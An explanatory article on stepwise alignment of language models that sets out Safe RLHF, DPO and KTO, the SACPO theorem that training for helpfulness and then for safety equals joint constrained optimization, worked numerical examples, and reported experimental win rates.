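# Stepwise alignment of language models: training for helpfulness, then for safety

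## Training for helpfulness within a safety limit

In stepwise alignment, developers fine-tune a large language model first to give helpful answers and then to give safe ones. It is a form of preference training, in which developers adjust a model using people's judgments about which of its answers are better. The aim is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its answers within a safety limit.

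Helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the question of how to become a serial killer. One response declines and mentions the legal risks. The other follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, so it ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for safety.

An annotator who must choose one response as better overall has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label does not record how. Two annotators can agree on which response is more informative and which is more dangerous, yet still give opposite labels. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference, the agreement rate was 61.65%. When they asked about the two qualities separately, it was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels, and their approval rate was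 at least 90% for the separate questions but under 80% for the single one. The gain in consistency is modest, since annotators still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgments. The larger benefit of separate labels is that developers can decide later how much weight to give safety.

### Reward, safety and the reference model

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. A language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses, called a policy. Preference training starts from a reference model, π_ref, usually one that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The reward r(x, y) scores how helpful y is as a response to x. The safety function g(x, y) scores how safe it is, with higher scores meaning safer responses. Some papers instead use a cost, the negative of g.

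Training that only pushes the reward up causes trouble. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, or drift towards text so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores stop being accurate. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. This is the average, over responses that the trained model itself produces, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The training objective becomes:

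maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over the trained model's responses, and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β allows large changes.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

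One line of algebra proves this by showing that the objective for each prompt equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_r. The proof does not depend on where the reward came from, so the same formula holds for any score in place of r, including a sum of scores.

Training is still necessary even with the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, there are far too many of them to add up, and nobody observes r directly.

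### Learning from comparisons

What annotators usually supply is comparisons: for prompt x, response y_w is better than response y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects these to scores. It assumes that

Pr(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that makes the observed comparisons as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, using a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). This requires generating and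 scoring new responses throughout training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the exact solution and rearrange it:

r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The reward now appears in terms of the model that is optimal for it. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), the part that nobody could compute, cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training, π_θ, and the reference model:

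loss = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The average is over the comparisons in the dataset. The quantity β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the reference model. It serves as the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

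*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs. The method is named after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO that point is the current divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which the algorithm estimates by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The loss decreases as the implicit reward of desirable responses rises above this point and that of undesirable ones drops below it. Each label has its own weight, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on undesirable examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In their tests KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, although a yes-or-no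 label carries less information than a comparison. Safety feedback often comes as yes-or-no labels, since moderators usually judge a response as either acceptable or unacceptable.

Pairwise comparisons determine a reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues show. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between those responses unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the optimal model also stay the same. This is harmless for helpfulness, where the aim is only to find the best model. But it makes a safety threshold difficult to set, because comparisons show only that one response is safer than another, not whether either is safe.

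### The constrained problem

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, state the task as follows:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[g(x, y)] ≥ b

The safety threshold b is the lowest average safety score that the constraint allows. This is weaker than what most people would mean by a safe model. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter condition, that every response should be harmless, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee the strict version. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) make the same change for the same reason in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, since the strict version would require controlling the harmfulness of every possible response.

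Because the constraint applies to the average safety score, good responses can offset bad ones. With b = 0, a model that scores +1 on 99 responses and −90 on the hundredth satisfies the constraint. The average is also taken over prompts, so the same model can satisfy the constraint on a mixture of mostly innocent questions and violate it on a mixture of hostile ones. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues define b as the required improvement over the reference model's average safety, rather than as an absolute level.

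The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a term of the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·(E[g(x, y)] − b), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as an exchange rate, at which one point of safety counts for as much as λ points of reward. Once λ has a fixed value, −λb is a constant and drops out of the optimization. What is left is the earlier KL-regularized problem with r + λg in place of r, so the earlier solution carries over:

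π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) + λ·g(x, y))/β)

This is the joint optimum for that value of λ. Raising λ increases the joint optimum's average safety or leaves it unchanged, and lowers its score on the helpfulness objective. The value that solves the constrained problem is λ*. If the model that maximizes helpfulness alone already meets the threshold, λ* is zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, λ* is the weight at which average safety equals b.

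Such a weight does not always exist. If b is higher than any model can reach, no value of λ will satisfy the constraint. The Slater condition excludes this case, and also the case where the safest possible model reaches b but cannot exceed it. It requires that some model have an average safety of at least b + ξ, for some ξ above zero. Wachi and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy in practice, because a model that refuses anything risky meets the condition even if it is useless.

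Under the Slater condition, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, a property known as strong duality. Maximizing r + λ*g with the KL penalty then solves the original problem. The condition also implies that λ* is at most the gap between the best constrained model and the cautious model on the helpfulness objective, divided by ξ. This is because the cautious model's Lagrangian value at λ* cannot exceed the optimum, and that value includes at least λ*·ξ for safety above the threshold. The bound is loose when the threshold is close to the highest safety any model can reach, because ξ is then tiny. It is also loose when the only models that exceed the threshold are ones that refuse nearly everything, because the gap in helpfulness is then large.

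This guarantees that a single number, λ*, can replace the safety limit, but its value must still be found separately.

### Safe RLHF, the joint approach

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues search for the model and the multiplier at the same time. They first train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmlessness comparisons. Annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss uses these labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which the comparisons alone could not establish.

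PPO then trains the language model on a combination of reward and cost. Between updates, the algorithm checks a running average of the cost. It raises λ, the weight on the cost, when the average is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under, so that training does not sacrifice reward for more safety than the limit requires. Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable λ.

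They ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. These gains cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new preference data, the second and third rounds added prompts written to attack the model, and the limit on average cost was tightened from 0 to −3 after the first round.

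The same group at Peking University built the dataset that much of the later work relies on. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference annotations. Annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave a single overall preference. Each question-answer pair is labeled for safety, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Wachi and colleagues used an earlier version with more than 30,000 expert evaluations and 14 categories of harm.

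Ji and colleagues used the two kinds of annotation to train three generations of Alpaca models, and measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point. Separate rankings gave helpfulness win rates 3 to 6 percentage points higher in all three cases. The harmlessness results were less even, with win rates of 94.0% against 88.6% for the second-generation model but 86.5% against 86.1% for the first. The models with separate rankings were trained with Safe RLHF and the others with ordinary RLHF, so the comparison supports combining separate data with a constraint but doesn't show how much each contributed. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to produce harmful questions, so most of the helpfulness rankings concern questions that a cautious model might decline to answer.

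Later papers have tried to give the joint approach stronger formal guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats interaction with a user as open-ended and proves convergence for two algorithms that need no fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further by requiring every model run during training, including those run only to collect feedback, to stay within the harmlessness limits.

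Safe RLHF is also criticized as computationally demanding and unstable. Du and colleagues note that it trains three models, namely the reward model, the cost model and the language model itself. It also has to adjust λ using noisy measurements of the language model while that model is changing. Wachi and colleagues consider it more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and say that it often produces models that are harmless but unhelpful. Their alternative, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), runs a method such as DPO or KTO twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, without reinforcement learning or separate reward and cost models.

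## Why two training steps can equal one

SACPO rests on Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues. If each training run reaches its exact optimum, training for helpfulness and then for safety gives the same model as optimizing for both at once. Apart from its data, the second run differs from the first in two settings: its reference model is π_r, the helpfulness-aligned model from the first run, and its penalty strength is β/λ instead of β.

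### The proof

For a fixed weight λ, the joint optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) + λ·g(x, y))/β) / Z_joint(x)

where Z_joint(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp((r + λg)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(λg/β)

The helpfulness step on its own has the solution π_r = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z_r(x), so π_ref·exp(r/β) equals Z_r(x)·π_r. Substituting this into the joint optimum gives

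π*(y|x) = π_r(y|x)·exp(λ·g(x, y)/β) / Y(x), where Y(x) = Z_joint(x)/Z_r(x)

The reward r has dropped out of the formula, because π_r already contains its whole effect.

A safety step produces this model because the exact solution holds for any score, reference model and penalty strength. Using g as the score, π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the penalty strength gives a model proportional to π_r·exp(λg/β), which is the joint optimum. Wachi and colleagues state the theorem for λ*, the weight that solves the constrained problem, but their proof works for any positive λ.

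Developers can run the safety step with ordinary DPO. Rearranging the last formula gives

g(x, y) = (β/λ)·log(π*(y|x)/π_r(y|x)) + (β/λ)·log Y(x)

The Y(x) term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two responses, just as Z(x) does in DPO for helpfulness. The loss keeps the same form, with π_r replacing π_ref and β/λ replacing β, and the second run needs no helpfulness data.

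### The same objective for every model

Theorem 1 describes only the optimum, which training a neural network seldom reaches exactly. But if π_r is exact, the safety step and the joint optimization have the same objective for every model π, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

To see this, take the logarithm of the formula for π_r:

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z_r(x)

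Substituting this into the penalty toward π_r gives

KL(π ‖ π_r) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(x, y)]/β + E[log Z_r(x)]

The last term does not depend on π. Changing the reference model from π_ref to π_r therefore has the same effect as adding a reward of r/β to the objective for each unit of penalty. Putting this into the objective of the safety step and multiplying by λ gives

λ·(E[g] − (β/λ)·KL(π ‖ π_r)) = E[r] + λ·E[g] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β·E[log Z_r(x)]

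The right-hand side is the joint objective minus a constant.

Two objectives related in this way rank every pair of models in the same order. So even if a network is too small to represent the joint optimum, the best model it can represent is the same under either objective. The gradients also point in the same direction at every model, although one procedure starts from π_r and the other from π_ref.

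The identity also explains how training on safety data can preserve helpfulness. The helpfulness objective equals its maximum value minus β·KL(π ‖ π_r), so the penalty for moving away from π_r is exactly the loss in that objective. The safety step maximizes average safety minus 1/λ times this loss, so a larger λ gives lost helpfulness less weight.

A similar substitution works inside the DPO loss. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt,

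(β/λ)·log(π_θ/π_r) = (1/λ)·(β·log(π_θ/π_ref) − r)

An earlier method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), uses the right-hand form. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as inserting the implicit reward of a model trained on one objective into the DPO loss for another. SACPO introduces the same implicit reward through the reference model. The two losses are identical when their weights and penalty strengths match.

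All of this assumes that the first step is solved exactly. If the first run ends at a different model, that model's implicit reward replaces r in every formula above.

### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses: a harmful but detailed answer, a safe and useful answer, and a refusal. In that order, let

π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (2, 1, 0), g = (−1, 1, 1)

with β = 1 and a safety threshold of b = 0.5. The harmful answer has the highest reward, as in the conflicts that motivated separate labels.

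The helpfulness step multiplies the three probabilities by e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. Dividing the products by their total, 4.71, gives π_r ≈ (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). The average reward rises from 1.3 to 1.74, but the average safety falls from 0 to −0.57.

For an average safety of 0.5, the harmful answer's probability must be 0.25, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The safety step multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by exp(−λ) and the probabilities of the other two by exp(λ), so it divides the odds of a harmful answer by exp(2λ). Those odds are about 3.64 to 1 under π_r and must become 1 to 3, which requires exp(2λ) ≈ 10.9 and λ ≈ 1.195. The resulting probabilities are (0.25, 0.602, 0.148). Applying the joint formula to π_ref in one step, with scores r + λg of about (0.805, 2.195, 1.195), gives the same probabilities.

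| Model | Harmful, detailed | Safe, useful | Refusal | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.300 | 0.000 |
| After helpfulness step only | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.742 | −0.569 |
| After safety step only | 0.084 | 0.550 | 0.366 | 0.718 | 0.832 |
| After both steps | 0.250 | 0.602 | 0.148 | 1.102 | 0.500 |

Under π_ref, the useful answer is 1.5 times as likely as the refusal. The helpfulness step raises this ratio to about 4.1. The safety step doesn't change it, because the two answers have the same safety score and the step uses the helpfulness-trained model as its reference.

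The optimum depends on the reference model in the penalty, not on the weights from which training starts, at least when optimization is exact. If a developer starts the second run from π_r but leaves π_ref in the penalty, with the same strength of β/λ, the optimum is the third row of the table. The model then refuses 37% of the time, and the helpfulness step has no effect on the result.

The example is also consistent with the claim about every model. The joint objective is 1.300 for the reference model, −0.414 for a model that always refuses, and 1.498 for the joint optimum. The safety step's objective, multiplied by λ, is −0.250, −1.964 and −0.052 for the same three models. The difference is always 1.550, the logarithm of the first step's total, 4.71. The penalty also measures the lost helpfulness correctly. The helpfulness objective is 1.550 for π_r and 0.901 for the joint optimum, and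 the difference of 0.649 equals the KL divergence between the two models.

### Reversing the steps

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the safety step can come first. In the example, the safety step then gives (0.084, 0.550, 0.366). The helpfulness step multiplies these by 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which after normalization gives (0.25, 0.602, 0.148) again. Wachi and colleagues note this in a remark after their theorem.

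For the reversal to work, each objective must keep its own penalty strength, β for helpfulness and β/λ for safety. If the strengths instead stayed in their original positions, with β for the first run and β/λ for the second, λ would in effect become a weight on helpfulness. In the example, training for safety with a strength of 1 and then for helpfulness with a strength of about 0.84 would produce a final model of (0.383, 0.514, 0.104), with an average safety of 0.23 instead of 0.5.

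The two routes also produce different intermediate models. With safety first, the intermediate model has an average safety of 0.83, well over the threshold, and the helpfulness step then brings it down to the threshold. A developer who checked the model against the threshold only after the safety step would learn little about the final model.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version. They wanted to measure how much each of several preference datasets contributes to a trained model, which would normally require training on every combination of datasets. They consider losses that depend only on the difference between two responses' log ratios, log(π/π_ref). These include DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which pushes this difference toward a fixed target. With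 these losses, training on a dataset changes the relative log-probability of two responses by an amount that does not depend on the reference model. The changes from successive datasets therefore add up, and the order of training does not matter.

The proof assumes that each loss has a minimum, that training reaches it, and that the minimum is unique apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The DPO loss may have no minimum. If one response wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps decreasing as the gap between their probabilities grows. The proof does not cover KTO, because KTO compares each response with a reference point rather than with another response. Wachi and colleagues say that their change of reference model and penalty strength is also valid for KTO, since its derivation uses the same exact solution, but they do not prove that the minimum of the KTO loss has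 the required form. In real training with IPO, Tamine and colleagues found that changing the order of the two steps changed the results by at most twice the typical gap between repeated runs.

Because the changes add up, it is also possible to train the two models separately from π_ref and combine them afterwards. For a complete response, the joint optimum is proportional to

π_r(y|x)·π_g(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

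where π_g is the model after a safety step alone. In the example, multiplying the second and third rows of the table, dividing by the first and rescaling gives the fourth. Tamine and colleagues warn that this formula scores complete responses and does not directly give a model that can generate them. The probability of a next token depends on all the ways in which the response could continue, so the correct combination would require a sum over all of them.

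### Several safety limits

Safety often has more than one part. A developer might want separate limits on toxicity, bias and leaks of private information. With safety functions g_1, ..., g_n and thresholds b_1, ..., b_n, the Lagrangian has one multiplier for each limit, and the joint optimum is proportional to

π_ref·exp(r/β)·exp(λ_1·g_1/β)· ... ·exp(λ_n·g_n/β)

Each factor corresponds to a training step. The first step trains for helpfulness with penalty strength β. Step i + 1 trains on g_i with penalty strength β/λ_i, using the model from the previous step as its reference. Wachi and colleagues prove this by induction in their Theorem 4. Their formula includes an additional normalizing term, which equals 1 because each step already produces probabilities that add up to one.

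The Slater condition now requires a single model that exceeds all the thresholds, by margins ξ_1, ..., ξ_n. The earlier bound on λ* then applies to each multiplier, using the corresponding margin.

Under the theorem, a developer can add a new limit at any time by running one more training step, but the multipliers depend on one another. Suppose that two safety functions are identical and that the second has a higher threshold. Any model that meets the second limit also meets the first, so the correct value of λ_1 is zero and the training step for that limit should be left out. If the developer had already trained for the first limit, the model would already have part of the safety it needs, and the second step would need a smaller weight than it would have had alone. When limits overlap only partly, adding a new one can change every earlier weight.

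### Helpfulness and safety as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives an interpretation that makes the result less surprising. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. The exact solution for π_r has the same form, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the fit to the evidence, and π_r as the posterior.

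On this reading, the safety step is a second update. The posterior from the helpfulness step becomes the new prior, and exp(λg/β) is the new evidence. Someone who learns two independent facts reaches the same conclusion whether they learn them in either order or both at once. The multiplier λ sets how many times the safety evidence is counted, so λ = 2 has the same effect as two safety steps with λ = 1.

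The evidence can also rule out some responses entirely. Korbak and colleagues discuss a rule that a dialogue system must never use a curse word. Multiplying the prior by zero for responses that break the rule and by one for all others removes the forbidden responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In the three-response example, banning the harmful answer after the helpfulness step would give (0, 0.803, 0.197). The safety step approaches this distribution as λ grows, and the distribution meets the strict condition that every response must be safe.

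The analogy does not help in choosing λ. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that in ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model determines how strongly the evidence counts. When a score or a loss replaces the probability model, someone has to choose this strength as part of specifying what they want from the decision. In the constrained problem, the strength comes from the safety threshold. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on such settings.

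### Why the penalty must be reverse KL

The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the responses of the reference model instead, and generally has a different value. Both belong to a large family, the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = average over π_ref of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL corresponds to f(u) = u·log u and forward KL to f(u) = −log u.

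Developers have a reason to consider other members of the family. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, note that reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of response, which reduces the diversity of its output. They extended DPO to several other divergences and found that the choice changes the balance between reward and diversity. For the divergences that their method covers, the optimal model is

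π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·h((r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For reverse KL, h is an exponential, apart from a constant factor, and so it turns a sum of scores into a product. Most functions do not have this property. For forward KL, the formula becomes

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·β/(c(x) − r(x, y))

Two forward KL steps in a row divide by (c_1 − r)·(c_2 − λg), which contains the product of r and g, while the joint optimum divides by c − r − λg, which depends only on their weighted sum. The constants c_1 and c_2 are the same for every response to a prompt, so they cannot in general make the two divisors equivalent.

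Applying forward KL to the three-response example, with the same β and λ, gives three different models:

| Training with forward KL | Harmful, detailed | Safe, useful | Refusal | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objectives together | 0.265 | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.470 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.272 | 0.514 | 0.214 | 0.456 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.486 | 0.372 | 0.142 | 0.028 |

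Training for helpfulness first comes fairly close to the joint result on safety, but the model refuses much more often. Training for safety first is much worse, and the model gives the harmful answer almost half the time. So even with perfect optimization, if a developer changes the penalty to gain diversity, two training steps no longer equal one, and their order affects the result.

Wachi and colleagues limit their theorem to reverse KL because their proof depends on exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b). By itself, this shows only that their proof fails for other divergences. The stronger claim, that no other f-divergence would work, comes from statistics. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) studied how to update beliefs about an unknown quantity when a loss function, rather than a full probability model, connects it to the data. They required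 that updating on one observation and then another give the same beliefs as updating on both together. They also assumed that the best new belief minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old one. They proved that the penalty must then be the KL divergence, with the new distribution in the first position, as in preference training.

Their requirement becomes the equality that SACPO uses when a response replaces the unknown quantity, and −r/β and −λg/β replace the two losses. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) shows that, within this family of divergences, KL is the only one for which the order never matters, whatever the loss or the set of possibilities. Other divergences may still give equal results in particular cases. For example, if every response to a prompt is equally safe, the safety step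 changes nothing under any of these penalties.

Developers can still combine models trained separately from the same π_ref when they use other divergences. For many of these, Shi and colleagues calculate the reward each model was trained on from the ratio π_i/π_ref, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They then take a weighted sum of the rewards and apply the formula for the optimal model once. With reverse KL, this reduces to multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, where the weights add up to one. The method doesn't apply to steps trained in sequence, because the second step penalizes distance from the first step's model instead of from π_ref. It also requires running all the models together to generate a response, and the practical version picks one token at a time, which only approximates the best complete response.

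### Earlier forms in control and optimization

The algebra is older than its use in language models. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), studied systems that move at random between states when left alone, according to what he called the uncontrolled transition probabilities. A controller can change these probabilities, but pays for doing so. Todorov later wrote the cost as

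q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where q(x) measures how undesirable state x is, p gives the uncontrolled probabilities of the next state, and u gives the controlled ones. The uncontrolled system corresponds to the reference model. As *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) sets out, the best controller multiplies p by exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from the next state, and rescales. A transition that is physically impossible has zero probability under p and remains impossible under u.

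The main benefit of Todorov's formulation is that the equation for the lowest future cost, v, becomes linear when written in terms of exp(−v). The equation is normally nonlinear and much harder to solve. Language models don't benefit in the same way, because they have too many possible responses for direct calculation.

Todorov's controller has a fixed reference, but the reference in SACPO moves after the first step, as it does in mirror descent. Mirror descent is a general optimization method that improves an objective through a series of steps, each with a penalty for moving away from the current point rather than the starting point. When the points are probability distributions and the penalty is KL, each step multiplies the current probabilities by exponentials and rescales them. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses such steps in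 reinforcement learning with several objectives. At each iteration, the algorithm combines the objectives into a single reward, with weights that can change over time, and improves the policy with a KL penalty for moving away from the current one.

In these terms, SACPO takes two mirror-descent steps, the first on r and the second on g. Mirror descent usually takes many small steps because its objective changes as the current point moves. Here r and g stay fixed, so one exact step on each is enough. Splitting either step into smaller ones would not change the result. For example, ten exact helpfulness steps with a penalty strength of 10β, each starting from the previous result, also end at π_r.

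## The two-step procedure and its results

SACPO puts the theorem into practice with two ordinary preference-training runs. A developer supplies the reference model π_ref, a dataset about helpfulness, a dataset about safety, a penalty strength β and a weight λ. Wachi and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. Choose a loss that suits the helpfulness data, such as DPO for comparisons or KTO for single labeled responses.
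2. Train a copy of π_ref with this loss, using π_ref as the reference model and β as the penalty strength. The result is π_r.
3. Choose a loss that suits the safety data. It can differ from the first one.
4. Train a copy of π_r with this loss, using π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the penalty strength. The result is the final model.

The safety run uses two copies of π_r. One stays fixed and supplies the reference probabilities, while training updates the other. The copies start out identical, so every response initially has an implicit reward of zero and every pair has a DPO loss of log 2, about 0.69.

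The safety threshold b does not appear in the procedure. The developer fixes λ in advance and learns only after training whether the final model meets the threshold. If it doesn't, the developer repeats only the safety run, because π_r does not depend on λ. Trying four values of λ therefore takes five training runs instead of eight.

### What separate runs allow

The two datasets don't have to share any prompts, and neither has to consist of comparisons. A company could train for helpfulness on ranked answers to customers' questions, then for safety on responses its moderators had marked acceptable or unacceptable. Wachi and colleagues contrast this with MODPO and constrained DPO (C-DPO), which adjusts λ between rounds of DPO. Both methods put a weighted sum of reward and safety into a single loss, so they need data that covers both qualities for the same responses and must use the same kind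 of loss for each.

A developer can also test π_r before training for safety and, if the first run went badly, fix the problem without having wasted a safety run.

Many openly available models have already been through preference training, so a developer can use one of them as π_r and run only the safety step. The theory allows this, with the model's implicit reward in place of r, but the developer may not know which responses that reward scores highly. If the original developers trained the model to refuse certain questions, its implicit reward already favors refusing, and the safety step adds to this. The original β may also be unknown. In that case λ has no clear meaning as an exchange rate, and the developer has to choose a penalty strength for the safety step and test its effect.

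### The 2024 experiment

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues had used for Safe RLHF. The first step used the helpfulness rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the second used its harmlessness rankings. Each step made three passes through the data and took about one hour on a workstation with eight A100 GPUs. The penalty strength was 0.1 in the helpfulness step. In the safety step it was 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 or 0.01, corresponding to λ values of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

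For each prompt, GPT-4 compared a response from the trained model with one from Alpaca-7B and scored each out of 10. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it preferred the trained model's response, so a model as good as Alpaca-7B would have a win rate of 0.5.

Dai and colleagues had judged both helpfulness and harmlessness on the same red-team prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful answers. In early tests, Wachi and colleagues noticed that on such prompts GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers did. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, and harmlessness on the 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study.

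Later evidence supports this decision. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate responses to 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. The raters gave a model without preference training a helpfulness score of 0.868, compared with about 0.5 for two safety-trained models. GPT-4 had ranked one of those two safety-trained models first for helpfulness.

The separation is incomplete, however, because GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness also included favoring responses that follow the user's instructions and expecting more helpful information from responses that are already safe. Because the two sets of prompts are so different, neither shows whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

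The main results are below. "Penalty" is the penalty strength in the last step of training.

| Training | Penalty | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | – | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| KTO for helpfulness only | 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| DPO for safety only | 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.811 |
| DPO, then DPO for safety | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.572 |
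| | 0.05 | 0.722 | 0.697 |
| | 0.025 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| | 0.01 | 0.627 | 0.793 |
| KTO, then DPO for safety | 0.1 | 0.734 | 0.676 |
| | 0.05 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.789 |
| | 0.01 | 0.595 | 0.856 |
| DPO, then KTO for safety | 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| | 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.530 |
| | 0.025 | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| | 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.454 |

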